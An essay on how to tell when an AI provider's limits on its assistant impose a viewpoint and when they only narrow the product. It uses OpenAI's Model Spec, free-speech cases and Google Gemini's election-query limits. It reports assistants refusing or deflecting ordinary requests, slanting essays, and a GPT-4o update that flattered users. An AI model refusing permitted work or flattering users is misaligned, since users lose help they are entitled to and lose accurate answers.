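# When an AI company's limits on its assistant impose a viewpoint, and when they only narrow the product

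## How a provider decides what its assistant will say

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The provider, the company that trains the model and sets its basic behaviour, decides much of what the assistant will assert, discuss and decline to do. Other businesses, called operators here and "developers" in OpenAI's documents, build products on the model and add their own limits. Critics accuse providers of using these decisions to press their own opinions on the public. Providers often answer that they are only setting the limits of a product, as any business does. Either description can be right, and the dispute is over how to tell which fits a given case.

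Suppose a student asks an assistant for an essay arguing that abortion law should be stricter. Five replies are possible.

1. Full help: the assistant writes the essay and makes the case as well as it can.
2. Help with a moral comment: the assistant writes the same essay and adds a paragraph, which the student did not ask for, on the harm that strict laws do to women.
3. A slanted answer: the essay looks like the one the student wanted, but it omits the best arguments and spends half its length on the other side's. This is steering, which means shaping the content of an answer towards an aim the user did not ask for.
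4. A deflection, which is a related reply that leaves the question unanswered without saying so. The student gets a short history of abortion law and no essay.
5. A refusal, which is an open statement that the assistant will not do what the student asked.

Viewpoint imposition means using control over an assistant's output to favour one answer to a contested question when the user hasn't chosen it. A scope decision sets which tasks or subjects a product covers, without favouring one answer over another.

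The first definition depends heavily on the user's choice. An essay that gives the student full help is entirely one-sided but imposes nothing, because the student asked for one side. OpenAI takes the same position in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks for balanced answers by default but wants the model to argue for almost any position on request. In one example, a user asks for the case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. The approved reply makes that case. The rejected reply is a refusal on the ground that height limits could hold back growth and harm ecosystems, which gives the user the opposing side instead.

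In the abortion essay example, the slanted answer and the added comment look like viewpoint imposition. But the definition also requires that somebody used their control to produce the slant, and the text of a reply doesn't show whether anyone did. The refusal and the deflection are even harder to classify, because either could come from a rule about the subject or a rule about the opinion. So it helps to know what shapes a reply.

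### Where providers and operators shape the output

There are seven main places.

- The training data is the text from which the model first learns. If it holds many able essays for one side of a question and few for the other, the model will probably write better essays for the first side. Users cannot inspect it.
- In training on preferred answers, people or other models compare sample replies, and the provider adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A company's taste can enter very directly here, through the instructions to the graders. Users do not normally see those either.
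- The behaviour document sets out in words what the provider wants, and anyone can read it if the provider publishes it. OpenAI released its first draft in May 2024, explaining in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that people should be able to understand and discuss such choices. Microsoft followed in September 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.
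- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users usually do not see it.
- Filters are separate programs that check requests or finished replies and block some of them. A user may notice the block but seldom learns the rule behind it.
- Usage policies are rules for people: what customers may do with the product, on pain of losing their accounts. Providers publish them.
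- The operator's settings narrow or redirect the model for one product. OpenAI's example is a recipe app whose assistant, when a user asks for sports news, offers help with cooking. The user sees the result and usually not the instruction.

A user can therefore read two of the seven, the behaviour document and the usage policies, and must guess at the rest from the replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product". Monitoring, enforcement, memory and the user's own saved instructions also affect what the user sees, and the Spec does not record every internal policy distinction. If ChatGPT refused the abortion essay, a critic who found no rule against such essays in the Spec still would not know whether somebody at the company had decided on the refusal or whether it came from, say, a filter.

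### Slant that nobody decided on

The refusal might also be unintended. OpenAI lists several ways its models come to depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the text or unintentionally teach behaviour that the Spec rules out, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model can also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when it meets something new.

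A political slant could arise in this way. Graders might dislike rude replies and have no instructions about abortion. If the rude samples they mark down happen to argue mostly for stricter abortion laws, the model may learn to be more timid about that position than about its opposite. A student who asked for an essay defending stricter laws would then get a worse one than a classmate on the other side, even though every grader had acted in good faith.

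In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's models, made it excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their providers' published rules, cites the episode because the Spec then in force prohibited such behaviour. Anyone who inferred OpenAI's policy from the model's output would have got it backwards. Similarly, biased answers on politics may do serious harm, but they are not enough to show that the provider chose the bias.

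OpenAI argues that publishing the intended behaviour lets outsiders tell a mistake in the model from a deliberate choice. This helps somewhat, because a slant that contradicts the published rule is more likely to be a mistake than one that agrees with it. But the evidence depends on the company's sincerity, since it could publish an even-handed rule and train the model towards something else.

An accidental slant can become a provider's choice. OpenAI writes that it treats unintended behaviour of this kind as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec so that the two agree. A provider that rewrites its rules to fit a political slant has adopted that slant. A provider that measures a slant, could correct it with modest effort, and leaves it alone is in a similar position, even though it hasn't written the slant into its rules.

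### The reasons OpenAI gives

The October 2025 Spec opens with three goals. OpenAI wants to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. The third goal had already appeared in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced an earlier version in February.

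Of the three goals, self-protection best supports the defence that an assistant's limits are ordinary product limits. A company with no view on abortion can still keep its assistant off the subject to avoid a lawsuit or bad press. Users also have the least reason to share this goal. If an assistant won't write a student's essay because the provider fears embarrassment, the student goes without help for the company's benefit, even if no opinion was involved.

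OpenAI balances this caution with a commitment to open discussion. In the February 2025 announcement, it said that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" so long as the model causes no significant harm. In the October text, it warns against avoiding topics in ways that might, at scale, exclude some viewpoints from public life. The company also reserves hard rules, which neither users nor operators can change, for cases where it believes they are necessary for everyone, because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure.

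OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but in its March 2026 post the company says it does not want its models to pursue that mission on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, operators and users, even when some people would dislike the result. If models obeyed or disobeyed according to the company's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI writes, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

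This is a good argument against a model that judges each request by its maker's politics. It is less convincing as evidence that the rules themselves are free of the maker's values. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same post, which says the meaning of "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making". Somebody has to decide which harms justify a refusal. OpenAI can still claim that it makes fewer such judgments than it could, and makes many of them in public.

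In one example in OpenAI's Spec, a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply notes that the industry faces heavy regulation and strong competition, then sets out a plan. The rejected reply says the founder must address ethical concerns before creating a business model, and lists ethical questions to consider. Both replies include things the user did not ask for, but a founder needs to know about regulation to carry out the plan, whereas the ethical questions require the user to justify wanting a plan at all. The example appears under a heading about giving context "without imposing a subjective moral judgment", which is close to the critics' own vocabulary.

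OpenAI does not apply the principle evenly. Elsewhere in the same Spec, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved reply begins with an unrequested reminder that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions. Stalin's crimes and the death toll from smoking are both settled fact, so that does not explain the difference. Perhaps a reader could mistake praise of Stalin for the assistant's own opinion, or would find it more offensive. OpenAI judged that one request needed a moral preface and the other did not, and a provider would have to make the same judgment about the abortion essay.

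OpenAI published a reorganised Spec on 29 October 2026. The new text, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and operators can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it expects them to enjoy hearing it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

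He also quotes a new passage that applies the March argument to individual users. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of the person's, and OpenAI calls this a risk of paternalism or worse. Protecting the company is not among the five values, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI has given up that motive, because the five values organise guidance for the model, while the "license to operate" appeared in a preamble about the company's own aims.

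OpenAI now wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. This may well produce better answers, but it also makes slant harder to trace. When a reply comes from a trained disposition instead of a written rule, outsiders have no rule to cite, and the provider's own staff may be unable to explain why the abortion essay came out weak.

### One refusal, two descriptions

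Finally, suppose the assistant gives the student the plain refusal, saying it cannot help with essays on abortion law. The provider and the student can describe this differently without either getting the facts wrong. The provider can call it a scope decision, because it sells a general writing tool, would rather stay out of the abortion dispute, and leaves the student free to write the essay without the tool. The student can call it viewpoint imposition, because they wanted to argue for stricter law and a company with a very large audience prevented its product from helping.

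The wording of a refusal is not enough to show whether a limit imposes a viewpoint or only narrows the product. OpenAI approves when the recipe app's assistant answers a question about sport by saying that its expertise is in cooking. It disapproves when a general assistant, asked for the story of Tiananmen Square, says that this is "beyond my current scope" and suggests another subject. It equally disapproves of a reply that describes the square's monuments and parades but omits the 1989 massacre. The recipe app and the general assistant give nearly the same excuse, but it is a believable account of the product's purpose only in the app, because the general assistant will discuss almost any other event in history.

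The abortion refusal lies somewhere between these cases. A general assistant helps with essays on thousands of subjects, so the provider can't say that it doesn't do essays, but it might sincerely want to keep out of one bitter dispute. The student would learn more by finding out whether the assistant also refuses a classmate who asks for an essay in favour of looser abortion law. If it does, the rule may cover the whole subject. Otherwise, the provider should explain why the assistant treated the two requests differently, even if the cause turns out to be a fault in training.

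## Limits on a subject and limits on an opinion

American free-speech law has long relied on the comparison between the student and the classmate. In some settings, judges let a public body exclude a whole topic, whatever opinion anyone expresses on it, but do not let it exclude only some opinions on that topic. The first kind of restriction is called a subject-matter rule and the second a viewpoint rule.

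This law comes from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which binds governments. A company can give its assistant an openly partisan rule without breaching it, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as the platform's own speech. The cases below therefore create no duty for AI companies, but they are useful because judges have spent half a century applying the distinction to difficult facts. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) starts from definitions of neutrality written for the state and argues that the same principles are relevant to private AI developers.

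### The American cases

In 1970 Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio legislature, tried to buy advertising space in the rail cars of the Shaker Heights transit system. Space was available and his poster met the copy standards, but the city's contract with its advertising agent banned political advertisements. The cars carried commercial advertisements and public service notices. In *Lehman v. Shaker Heights* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4.

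Justice Blackmun wrote for four of the five justices in the majority (FindLaw reproduces the opinions). He reasoned that the city was running a business and, like a newspaper, did not have to accept every advertisement. The city wanted to reduce the chances of abuse, avoid any appearance of favouritism, and spare passengers who could not get away from the advertisements. Because the owner was a government, its policy could not be "arbitrary, capricious, or invidious", but he thought this one was reasonable. The Ohio Supreme Court had observed that the policy treated all candidates alike. Justice Douglas cast the fifth vote because he thought commuters had a right not to have messages forced on them.

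A provider that keeps its assistant out of politics can use only some of this reasoning. Someone who has typed a question and wants an answer is not much like a captive passenger. The worry about favouritism applies better, since a reader could easily mistake a campaign speech written by ChatGPT for OpenAI's opinion.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected to how the city defined the banned subject. He noted that the city would accept an advertisement for snowmobiles but reject one that asked the public to support limits on their noise and environmental damage. He doubted that anyone could accurately separate ideological speech from the rest, and he saw no evidence that political posters disturbed passengers more than other posters did. The same problem arises for any assistant that writes marketing copy but avoids politics. Such a rule favors neither candidate in an election, but it lets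 the assistant help the snowmobile dealer and not the dealer's critics.

Google has applied a rule much like the one in Shaker Heights to the ads it carries. According to its *Update to the political content policy (October 2024)* (2024), the company would pause all ads related to US elections after the last polls closed on 5 November 2024, including ads that merely referred to the elections or their outcome. The pause applied to both parties' ads for the same period.

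The next two cases concern religion, which can be a subject or an opinion. In *Lamb's Chapel* (1993), a school district in New York State let outside groups use its rooms after hours for social and civic purposes but not for religious ones. A church asked to show films in which a Christian psychologist gave advice on raising children. The district refused, and a lower court accepted that a rule against all religious uses favoured no viewpoint. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because child-rearing was a permitted subject and the district had excluded only religious approaches to it.

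*Rosenberger* (1995) split the Court five to four. The University of Virginia used student fees to pay the printing bills of student publications, but excluded any activity that primarily promoted a belief "in or about a deity or an ultimate reality". It refused to pay about $5,900 for *Wide Awake*, a magazine that discussed subjects such as racism and eating disorders from a Christian perspective. Justice Souter argued for the four dissenters that the rule was neutral because it excluded atheists and agnostics who argued against religion as well as Christian, Muslim and Jewish advocacy. He reasoned that a university that refuses to fund either side of the argument about religion is excluding a subject without favouring a side.

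Justice Kennedy replied for the majority that this argument assumes every debate has two sides. In a student debate about racism, a Christian, an atheist and a secular liberal may each have a different answer, and a rule that removes the first two leaves the third with less competition. He wrote that silencing several voices only means that "the debate is skewed in multiple ways". He also conceded that the distinction between subject and viewpoint is not precise.

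Both judges have a point, because they are considering different questions. The university's rule excluded both sides of the debate over whether a god exists, but on the question of what to do about racism, it excluded some answers and paid to print others. Kennedy's question seems the better one here, since the university already funded magazines on public affairs in general and *Wide Awake* was trying to join them.

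In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down, seven to two, Minnesota's ban on wearing any "political" badge, button or other insignia inside polling places. The Court accepted that a state may keep campaigning away from voters while they vote, and that the ban did not single out a side on its face, but it found the word "political" too vague to apply reliably. The state's lawyer told the justices that the ban would cover a shirt printed with the text of the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, but not one with the text of the First Amendment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state needs a sensible basis for telling what may come in from what must stay out. Without one, election officials' own politics may shape what they count as political.

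The same can happen with an instruction to avoid political topics. Graders, filters or the model itself have to decide what counts as political. If they tend to treat one side's claims as common sense and the other side's as politics, the instruction will restrict a viewpoint, even though its wording only names a subject.

### Refusing a message and refusing a customer

The UK Supreme Court drew another distinction in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018). Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" from a Belfast bakery. The owners, Christians who opposed gay marriage, cancelled the order and refunded him. Businesses in Northern Ireland may not discriminate against customers because of their sexual orientation, religious belief or political opinion. The lower courts ruled for Lee.

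The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts. Lady Hale wrote that the owners objected to the message, not to Lee himself, and would have refused the same cake to a heterosexual customer. She found the claim about political opinion harder because the slogan was closely connected to Lee's own opinion, but held that the law should not force people to express a message with which they deeply disagree.

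An assistant could refuse to write an essay for anyone, or it could write the essay for some users and refuse others because of what it has inferred about their politics. Any assistant that remembers earlier conversations could do the second. Fisher and colleagues propose a condition that rules this out, called uniform neutrality, which requires a system to give about the same output for a request regardless of the accompanying data, such as facts about the user. They write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the system, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of accompanying data.

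But a provider could meet that condition and still refuse every essay in favour of stricter abortion law, as long as it refused them to everyone. The Belfast bakery's owners had a similar viewpoint rule, refusing to promote one answer in a live political dispute, and the court allowed it. A company that shows it treats all its customers alike has therefore answered the serious charge of discriminating between them, but it could still be imposing a viewpoint.

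### How broadly to describe a rule

The disagreement in *Rosenberger* comes up whenever somebody classifies a rule, because the result depends on how broadly they describe the subject. Lawyers call this the level of generality.

Three rules might each lead an assistant to refuse the student's essay. The first, "No abortion arguments," is a subject-matter rule, so the assistant refuses both the student who wants stricter abortion law and the classmate who wants looser law.

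The rule "no arguments for restricting rights" doesn't mention abortion, but for anyone who regards abortion as a right, it blocks the student and lets the classmate through. The student could object that looser law restricts the rights of the unborn. The provider would then have to decide whose rights count, which is a large part of what the two students disagree about. The rule does not always favour the left, since it would also block the case for tighter gun control. Its refusals might even balance out across many topics, but it is still a viewpoint rule because on each question it removes one answer and leaves the other.

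A rule against "harmful content" can limit a subject or an opinion. If it covers instructions for making explosives, it applies regardless of the user's politics. If "harmful" extends to arguments that might distress a group of people, the rule will probably block one side of disputes over immigration or gender far more often than the other. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* cites the organisation's February 2024 assessment of six leading AI systems, which found that excessively broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions.

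A complaint about Gemini, Google's assistant, shows how hard it is to classify such a rule from outside. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Gemini named several Republican senators and no Democrats as violators of its hate-speech policies. This would be strong evidence of bias if Democrats had made comparable statements and Gemini had left them out, but a list of names is not enough to establish that.

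A company can defend almost any viewpoint rule as a subject-matter rule by defining the subject narrowly enough. If it bans arguments for stricter abortion law, for example, it could say that it has only closed the topic of stricter abortion law. Critics can also make a subject-matter rule look like a viewpoint rule by defining the subject more broadly. If the subject is an election, a voter who thinks abortion is the most important issue could say that a ban on all abortion arguments removes the best reason for voting one way.

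*Lamb's Chapel* suggests a partial solution, which is to start from the questions the owner has already opened. A general assistant writes persuasive essays on nearly every public question, including "should abortion law be stricter?" A rule that removes every answer to a question that broad closes a subject, while a rule that removes only some answers is a viewpoint rule. People can still disagree about how broadly to define the question, but a provider can no longer pick whichever description suits it.

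Six sample rules for a general assistant come out as follows.

| Sample rule | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss only cooking. | Subject-matter rule | Every political question is out, along with every answer to it. |
| Write no arguments about abortion law. | Subject-matter rule | The student and the classmate both get a refusal. |
| Write no arguments for restricting rights. | Viewpoint rule | For any one right, the case for limits is out and the case against them is in. |
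| Write no arguments from religious belief. | Viewpoint rule on most questions | Secular answers to the same questions remain, as in *Lamb's Chapel*. |
| Discuss nothing political. | Subject-matter rule on paper, either in practice | Somebody must decide what is political, as in *Mansky*. |
| Produce nothing harmful. | Either | It depends on whether "harmful" covers opinions. |

A viewpoint rule can be acceptable. "Write no praise of genocide" is a viewpoint rule, and few people would want a provider to balance it by also refusing to condemn genocide. Calling something a viewpoint rule means only that the provider has favoured an answer, not that the question was open enough for that to matter.

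### Google's limits on election questions

Google's limit on election questions is the best-documented subject-matter rule for an assistant. In December 2023, the company said in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that from early 2024 it would restrict the types of election questions that Bard (later renamed Gemini) and its experimental AI search would answer. It said it was doing this "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

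By March 2024, Google's limits on Gemini's election answers applied in the United States and were being extended to India and other countries, TechCrunch reported. Gemini gave a preset message in response to questions about parties, candidates or politicians. Questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump got the same treatment, according to The Guardian's *Google’s AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024). When Tech Monitor asked whether Biden should win a second term and how to register to vote in the UK, Gemini replied to both questions that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. The Decoder reported that when Gemini would not confirm that Biden had won in 2020, Google said it avoided election results worldwide.

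In August 2024 Google extended the limits to other products, including the AI summaries in Search and image generation in Gemini. It also explained its reasons more fully, saying that users depend on it for reliable information about candidates, voting and results, and that the technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". On election day, Fortune (2024) found that Gemini was still declining to discuss "elections and political figures right now".

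As written, this is a very broad subject-matter rule. Haman and Školník (2024) report in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* that Gemini would not even answer "What are elections?". The rule also blocked questions about the attempt on Trump's life, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. A rule this broad denies users many answers, but it is hard to find a political party that it helps.

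Google applied it unevenly, however. Once a day for 24 days around the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Haman and Školník asked Gemini to rate the parties in each of the 27 EU countries, using the same English wording for every country. Gemini answered 139 of 648 requests, including 17 of 24 about Cyprus, one of 24 about Poland, and none about seven countries. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues tested different questions on the European and American elections of 2024, by hand and in five languages, and Gemini answered only 2%. The difference may come from the questions, since a filter triggered by election words could miss a long request for a table of parties.

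The gaps are probably not evidence of a viewpoint rule. Each of Haman and Školník's requests listed all of a country's parties, so a refusal withheld every party's ratings at once. Voters in Poland got fewer ratings than voters in Cyprus, but no Polish party was treated worse than its rivals. Microsoft applied its election limits much less evenly. Its Copilot chatbot blocked 96% of the questions about the US election that Stanusch and colleagues asked in English and 20% of the same questions in German. The difference looks more like poor engineering than politics, but it still gave people different access to information depending on their language.

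Accuracy is a neutral reason for such a rule, and there is good evidence that inaccuracy was a real problem. AlgorithmWatch tested Gemini's model before three German state elections in 2024 through the API, the interface that software developers use, and found that 45% of answers were inaccurate before two of the elections and 60% before the third. Google blocked election questions very effectively in the browser chatbot but let developers get the same unreliable answers. Protecting Google's reputation would explain this pattern at least as well as protecting voters.

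Outside pressure may also have influenced the companies. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* says that Google and Microsoft added their blocks after investigations into chatbots and a request for information from the European Commission. But the Commission sent its request in March 2024, three months after Google announced its limits, so the request could have led Google to widen them but not to introduce them.

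Some critics thought the rule favored one side. NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025), from a conservative advocacy site, complained that Gemini would not give the time or place of the ceremony while ChatGPT and Grok did. But Gemini gave its usual refusal about elections and political figures, which it had also applied to Biden. More troubling, 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reports that Gemini answered "where is Israel?" but sent users who asked "where is Palestine?" to Google Search. A rule about the conflict as a whole would have blocked both questions. The reporters could not establish why Gemini treated the questions differently, though a careless list of sensitive words might explain it.

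Google still had the limits in place in March 2025, months after the 2024 elections. TechCrunch, in a report reposted by All Global News, called Google an outlier because Claude, ChatGPT and Meta AI answered the questions that Gemini refused.

By the autumn of 2026 Google had largely changed course. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that Google was rolling out polling places, registration deadlines and live results across Search and the Gemini app. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) said the official voting data was due to reach the app "soon". Google's elections page, *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, now describes the company's AI tools as neutral and designed to "offer a range of perspectives when asked for an opinion".

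Accuracy was still a problem in May 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study of four chatbots, including Gemini, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, cites another study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Google now accepts a risk that it once gave as its reason for not answering. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argues for answering because accurate and impartial replies can help the democratic process. A company with no political preference could adopt either policy, so Google's earlier silence was a choice that the subject did not force on it.

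### Who decides what is too controversial

On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, users noticed that AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but would not say who won in 2020. It told them to consult the official results (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). The Gemini app answered the same question correctly when Katz tried it (Katz, 2026, *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*).

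The level of generality also matters here. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, found that AI Mode deflected both when asked whether Biden had won in 2020 and when asked whether Trump had. Across the last three presidential elections, though, it gave the result both times Trump won and withheld it when he lost in 2020, an election he has long maintained was rigged.

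Google blamed a "technical gap" in the system that checks election answers against news reports or historical records, and said the same fault affected answers about the 2022 Senate races. The Senate races support Google's explanation, since a rule written to please Trump would hardly need to cover them. But Molloy notes that AI Mode answered people who connected through Canada or Taiwan, and Google did not explain why. AI Mode was naming Biden again by that evening. Molloy concludes that nobody outside Google can tell whether this was a glitch or a decision.

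Suppose it had been a decision, and Google had defended it as staying out of a controversial subject. The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose which subjects are controversial, and that choice is itself a political judgement. Brennan made a version of this objection about the snowmobiles. Fisher and colleagues go further, arguing that it is impossible to avoid taking some kind of position on any political topic.

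The usual reply is that deciding whether a question is disputed is different from deciding who is right. People on both sides of the abortion debate can agree that there is a debate, so a provider can stay out of it without having an opinion on abortion. Providers can also use tests that don't depend on their own taste, for instance by covering every measure on a ballot. Fisher and colleagues accept part of this reply. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and conclude that developers should try to get closer to neutrality even if they can't reach it.

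This reply is convincing for abortion, but it fails when people disagree about whether there is a real dispute. People who say the 2020 election was stolen want others to treat the result as an open question, while those who accept the result, as the courts did, say it is already settled. A company that put the result on a list of controversial subjects would give the first group much of what it wants, even if its assistant declined to comment.

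Google's 2024 rule avoided this problem because it withheld results for every election, so applying it didn't require an opinion about the 2020 election. Borderline cases still required judgement, as the refusals about the assassination attempt and the inauguration showed. But a provider has far fewer such judgements to make if it blocks questions about all elections than if it blocks only those about elections people are angry about.

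## Whether declining to answer is neutral

Google's 2024 rule kept Gemini quiet about every election, which spared the company most decisions about which results were in dispute. A critic can still object that the silence was itself a political act. The objection applies to refusals of every kind, and it goes like this:

1. Users rely on the assistant to learn things and to write.
2. Withholding help changes what they can learn or say.
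3. The provider chose to withhold the help.
4. So the provider has taken a side.

Some people rely on an assistant more than others. A student with a free evening can write the abortion essay alone, while someone who struggles with English and owes the city council a letter by Friday may have no other help. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech argued in early 2024 that market power sets AI providers apart from other companies. They said people who want AI to write something will most likely end up using one of a few chatbots, especially ChatGPT or Gemini.

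Both refusing and helping change what people can learn or say. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that training an assistant to have no effect on people's beliefs could not make it neutral, because it would have to lie to stop them from changing their minds. So a refusal isn't partisan merely because it affects the user. The size of the effect also matters. When Gemini would not name the winner of an election, most users lost only the time it takes to do a web search.

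It is often unclear whether the provider chose to withhold an answer, since a refusal can come from a carelessly built filter or a fault in training. Even when the provider did choose to, that decision does not by itself amount to taking a side.

The critic's conclusion follows only if the silence helps one side more than the other, or if the provider kept quiet in order to help one. The first three steps establish neither. If the assistant refuses both the student who wants stricter abortion law and the classmate who wants looser law, both lose a helper and neither cause obviously gains. Without one of these added premises, the argument would also prove that the company behind the recipe app has taken a side on abortion and every other topic outside cooking.

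Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt report that every chatbot in their test refused to write posts against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, while most of them wrote posts in favour. The difference between the two replies shows the favouritism without any theory about silence. It is harder to show that silence favours a side even when the assistant refuses all sides, but OpenAI has come close to asserting that it does.

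### OpenAI's rule against avoiding topics

OpenAI (2025) wrote in its February 2025 Model Spec, under the heading "No topic is off limits", that refusing to discuss a divisive subject "is itself a form of agenda" and "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". It also wrote that the model should never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive or controversial.

OpenAI kept this wording in the October 2025 version. Mowshowitz judged that the October 2026 rewrite left the philosophy much the same, so the principle has probably survived, though the wording may have changed.

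"Agenda" is a strong word here, because OpenAI also tells the model to have no agenda of its own. Yet OpenAI gave the rule against avoiding topics its lowest rank, guideline, which users and operators can override implicitly through context. The rule about objective answers ranks one level higher. In October 2025 OpenAI promised that customisation and localisation of its own consumer products would never override anything above a guideline, except where the law requires it. The promise therefore protects the rule about objective answers in ChatGPT but not the rule against avoiding topics, so OpenAI could still make ChatGPT avoid a subject in one country, for example.

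OpenAI illustrates the rule with the question about Tiananmen Square, where the claim about the status quo is very persuasive. The Chinese government doesn't want people to discuss the massacre, and the approved reply mentions that censors keep it out of newspapers and textbooks. An assistant that changes the subject gives that government what it wants. Abortion is different because neither side is trying to stop the subject from coming up, so a refusal gives neither the student nor the classmate what they want.

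A weaker version of the claim does apply to abortion. Losing a helper hurts people who want to change the law more than people who like it, because reformers have to persuade somebody. But abortion law differs greatly among American states, so the refusal burdens the classmate more where the law is strict and the student more where it is loose. A refusal that favours opposite sides in neighbouring states is hard to describe as the provider's opinion about abortion, and at most it makes changing the law slightly harder everywhere.

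### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues concede to critics that full neutrality is impossible, that the middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other, and that doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side, as when a country's neutrality in a conflict benefits the stronger nation. But they hold that some replies can be more partisan than others, following Raz, who wrote that one can deviate from complete neutrality "to a greater or lesser extent".

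Taking a side is a matter of degree, though the argument against refusal treats it as all or nothing. A refusal might slightly favour existing law, while a slanted essay strongly favours one party. A provider that cannot be perfectly neutral still has a reason to prefer the less partial option.

Fisher and colleagues describe four techniques for a single reply. They write M(x) for the output of a system M to a request x.

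- Refusal is an empty output, M(x) = ∅. Users easily understand what has happened, but it frustrates them, and it can do harm if, say, members of a minority group cannot find out what their rights are.
- Avoidance, the same thing as deflection here, is a related reply that stays at more than a set distance from the answer the user wanted: dist(M(x), {y\*}) > k. Asked what share of a budget should go to schools, the model might say that schools serve children from 5 to 18. It can also mislead. If the model answers that schools now get 30%, a reader may take this as approval of the figure.
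- Reasonable pluralism gives all the reasonable viewpoints, M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague on purpose. Somebody must therefore decide which views qualify, the replies grow long, and a poorly supported view can look as credible as its rival.
- Output transparency gives a biased answer together with a description of its bias, M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}. The label helps the user judge the answer but does not cancel its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.

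They also rate each technique on five qualities.

| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair to all views | Respects the user's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings are debatable. It seems odd to call refusal fair after arguing that inaction favours the stronger side. The two claims are compatible if "fair" describes only the reply, which promotes no view, and not its effects. A critic who cares about those effects would not accept the rating.

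By Stray's definition of neutrality, an assistant has to answer well to be neutral. On a controversial topic, he wants an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. He calls this "maximum equal approval". A refusal can be equal, since nobody on either side will find their perspective in it, but it falls far short of the most approval an answer could get.

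A reply can look neutral on its own and still be part of a biased pattern. Fisher and colleagues note that a system that refuses only one side's requests is biased overall, even if each refusal looks correct. They therefore add three techniques that apply to a system's behaviour as a whole.

Uniform neutrality is defined partly as giving the same answer to every user, but it also covers comparable topics. If the system expresses a sentiment about Trump, it should express a similar one about Obama. Applied to refusals, the same standard would have required Gemini to answer both "where is Israel?" and "where is Palestine?" or decline both. Uniform neutrality also reduces personalisation, and an assistant that ignores everything about the user is poorly placed to recommend a candidate.

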